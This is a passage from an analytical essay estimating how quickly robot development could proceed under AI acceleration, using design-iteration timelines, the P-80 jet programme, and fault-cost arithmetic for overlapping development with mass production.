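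*AI 2027* allows about the same time for designs that are "generations ahead". If those designs needed four rounds, even the fast workshops in the last row of the schedule table would take seven and a half months to deliver a qualified robot, before mass production began. The scenario would work only if the new parts needed very few corrections or factories started production before development was complete.

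Aschenbrenner's "few years of delay" requires a much smaller speed-up. With instant design and no improvement in the physical work, two generations of 17 months each would take just under three years. Binder expects the build-up of production to take several years, which would leave time for three generations of 13 months each.

Timothy Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years until robots reach mass use covers both development and the growth of production. If development took six successive generations, it would last 12 years at 24 months each, six and a half years at 13 months, and three years at six months. In that case, a faster designer would shorten his forecast considerably, but not to a year or two.

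### Redesigning the robot while factories produce it

Binder's plan takes later designs off the critical path, but it risks factories making many robots before anyone discovers a serious fault.

The American army took this risk with the P-80, the production version of Lockheed's jet. Three weeks after the prototype's first flight, it asked for a version with a more powerful engine, which needed a body 25% heavier. About a week later it approved an order for 500 of this new version, which had not yet flown, according to Air & Space Magazine. When the first one flew, in June 1944, its controls were too sensitive and the cockpit reached 180°F (82°C). At least seven test pilots died in the programme. Despite the rush, the aircraft was not used in combat until 1950, in Korea, and so missed the Second World War, for which it was meant.

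A robot factory could make far more than 500 faulty machines. Suppose a factory makes a million robots a year from its first day, and each robot has a gearbox that wears out at 5,000 hours. The first robots reach that age after about seven months of continuous work, when the factory has made about 570,000. If a new gearbox takes another three and three quarter months to develop and tool, the factory will have made nearly 900,000 by then, unless the company stops production.

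This may be less serious than it sounds. On Davidson and Hadshar's figures, a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. After 5,000 hours it has done about $137,000 worth of work, so the company would come out ahead even if it scrapped the whole robot. Replacing only the gearbox would cost much less.

Faults that appear earlier are more expensive. In the six-month plan, the qualification stage ends after about 1,100 hours, so it would miss a fault that appears at 1,500. The first robots to fail would have done only about $41,000 worth of work each, and the factory would have made about 170,000 robots by then. The company could reduce this risk by starting a life test on prototype gears when toolmaking begins, which would give it about 3,300 hours of evidence before the first sale. Production gears might still wear differently from the prototypes.

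These calculations leave out injuries and the risk that failures cause a crisis. If robots run the factories that make their own spare parts, a fault that stops most of them in the same month could also halt repairs.

Companies can limit the damage by expanding production in steps, keeping a small group of robots running well ahead of the rest, and designing joints that a worker can replace in minutes. Running that group three months ahead would cut the number of affected robots from 570,000 to about 320,000. Some changes are also easy to make during production. S&P Global reports that Chinese carmakers now make changes within weeks or months of a crash or security test, especially when the car's structure stays the same. A new cable cover on a robot would be a similar change, but a wider gearbox that needs a new leg would not.

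Overlapping development with production therefore makes most sense when the first robot is made mostly of proven parts. The company can use that robot while it develops the next, but the overlap can't provide evidence about a new joint before the joint has run.

### Robots that build the next prototypes

The first programme has to rely on people and existing machines, but later ones could use the robots it produced. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes similar feedback loops in AI and computer chips. When AI improves the software that improves AI, each round is delayed by the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. When AI and robots build more chip factories, the delay is years, though it might shrink as technology improves. The delay for robot development probably falls between the two, since building a prototype takes longer than copying a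 model but doesn't require a new chip factory.

Robots would help first with work that now stops when people go home. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times as many as a 40-hour working week. If people's working hours limit half of a six-week build, and furnaces, transport and other fixed delays limit the rest, robots working around the clock at human speed would cut the build to about 3.7 weeks. By Amdahl's law, even faster robots could not cut it below three weeks, because three weeks of fixed delays would remain.

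Over several generations the effect could be much larger. As an optimistic illustration, suppose the first programme takes 13 months, of which three are a life test that nobody can shorten. If each generation of robots halves the rest of the time needed for the next, the programmes take 13, 8, 5.5 and 4.25 months. The four would take about two and a half years in total, compared with eight years at 24 months each. Most of the acceleration comes after the first robot, so even if this is right, a six-month first programme is no more likely.

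Robot workshops would also change how engineers use prototypes. In Loch and colleagues' model, cheaper tests favour testing more designs at once. When tests are faster, it favours running more rounds, because the team can learn from one result before it builds the next version. If robots could make a new leg in three days, engineers might do better to build one leg after another than to build 30 at once.
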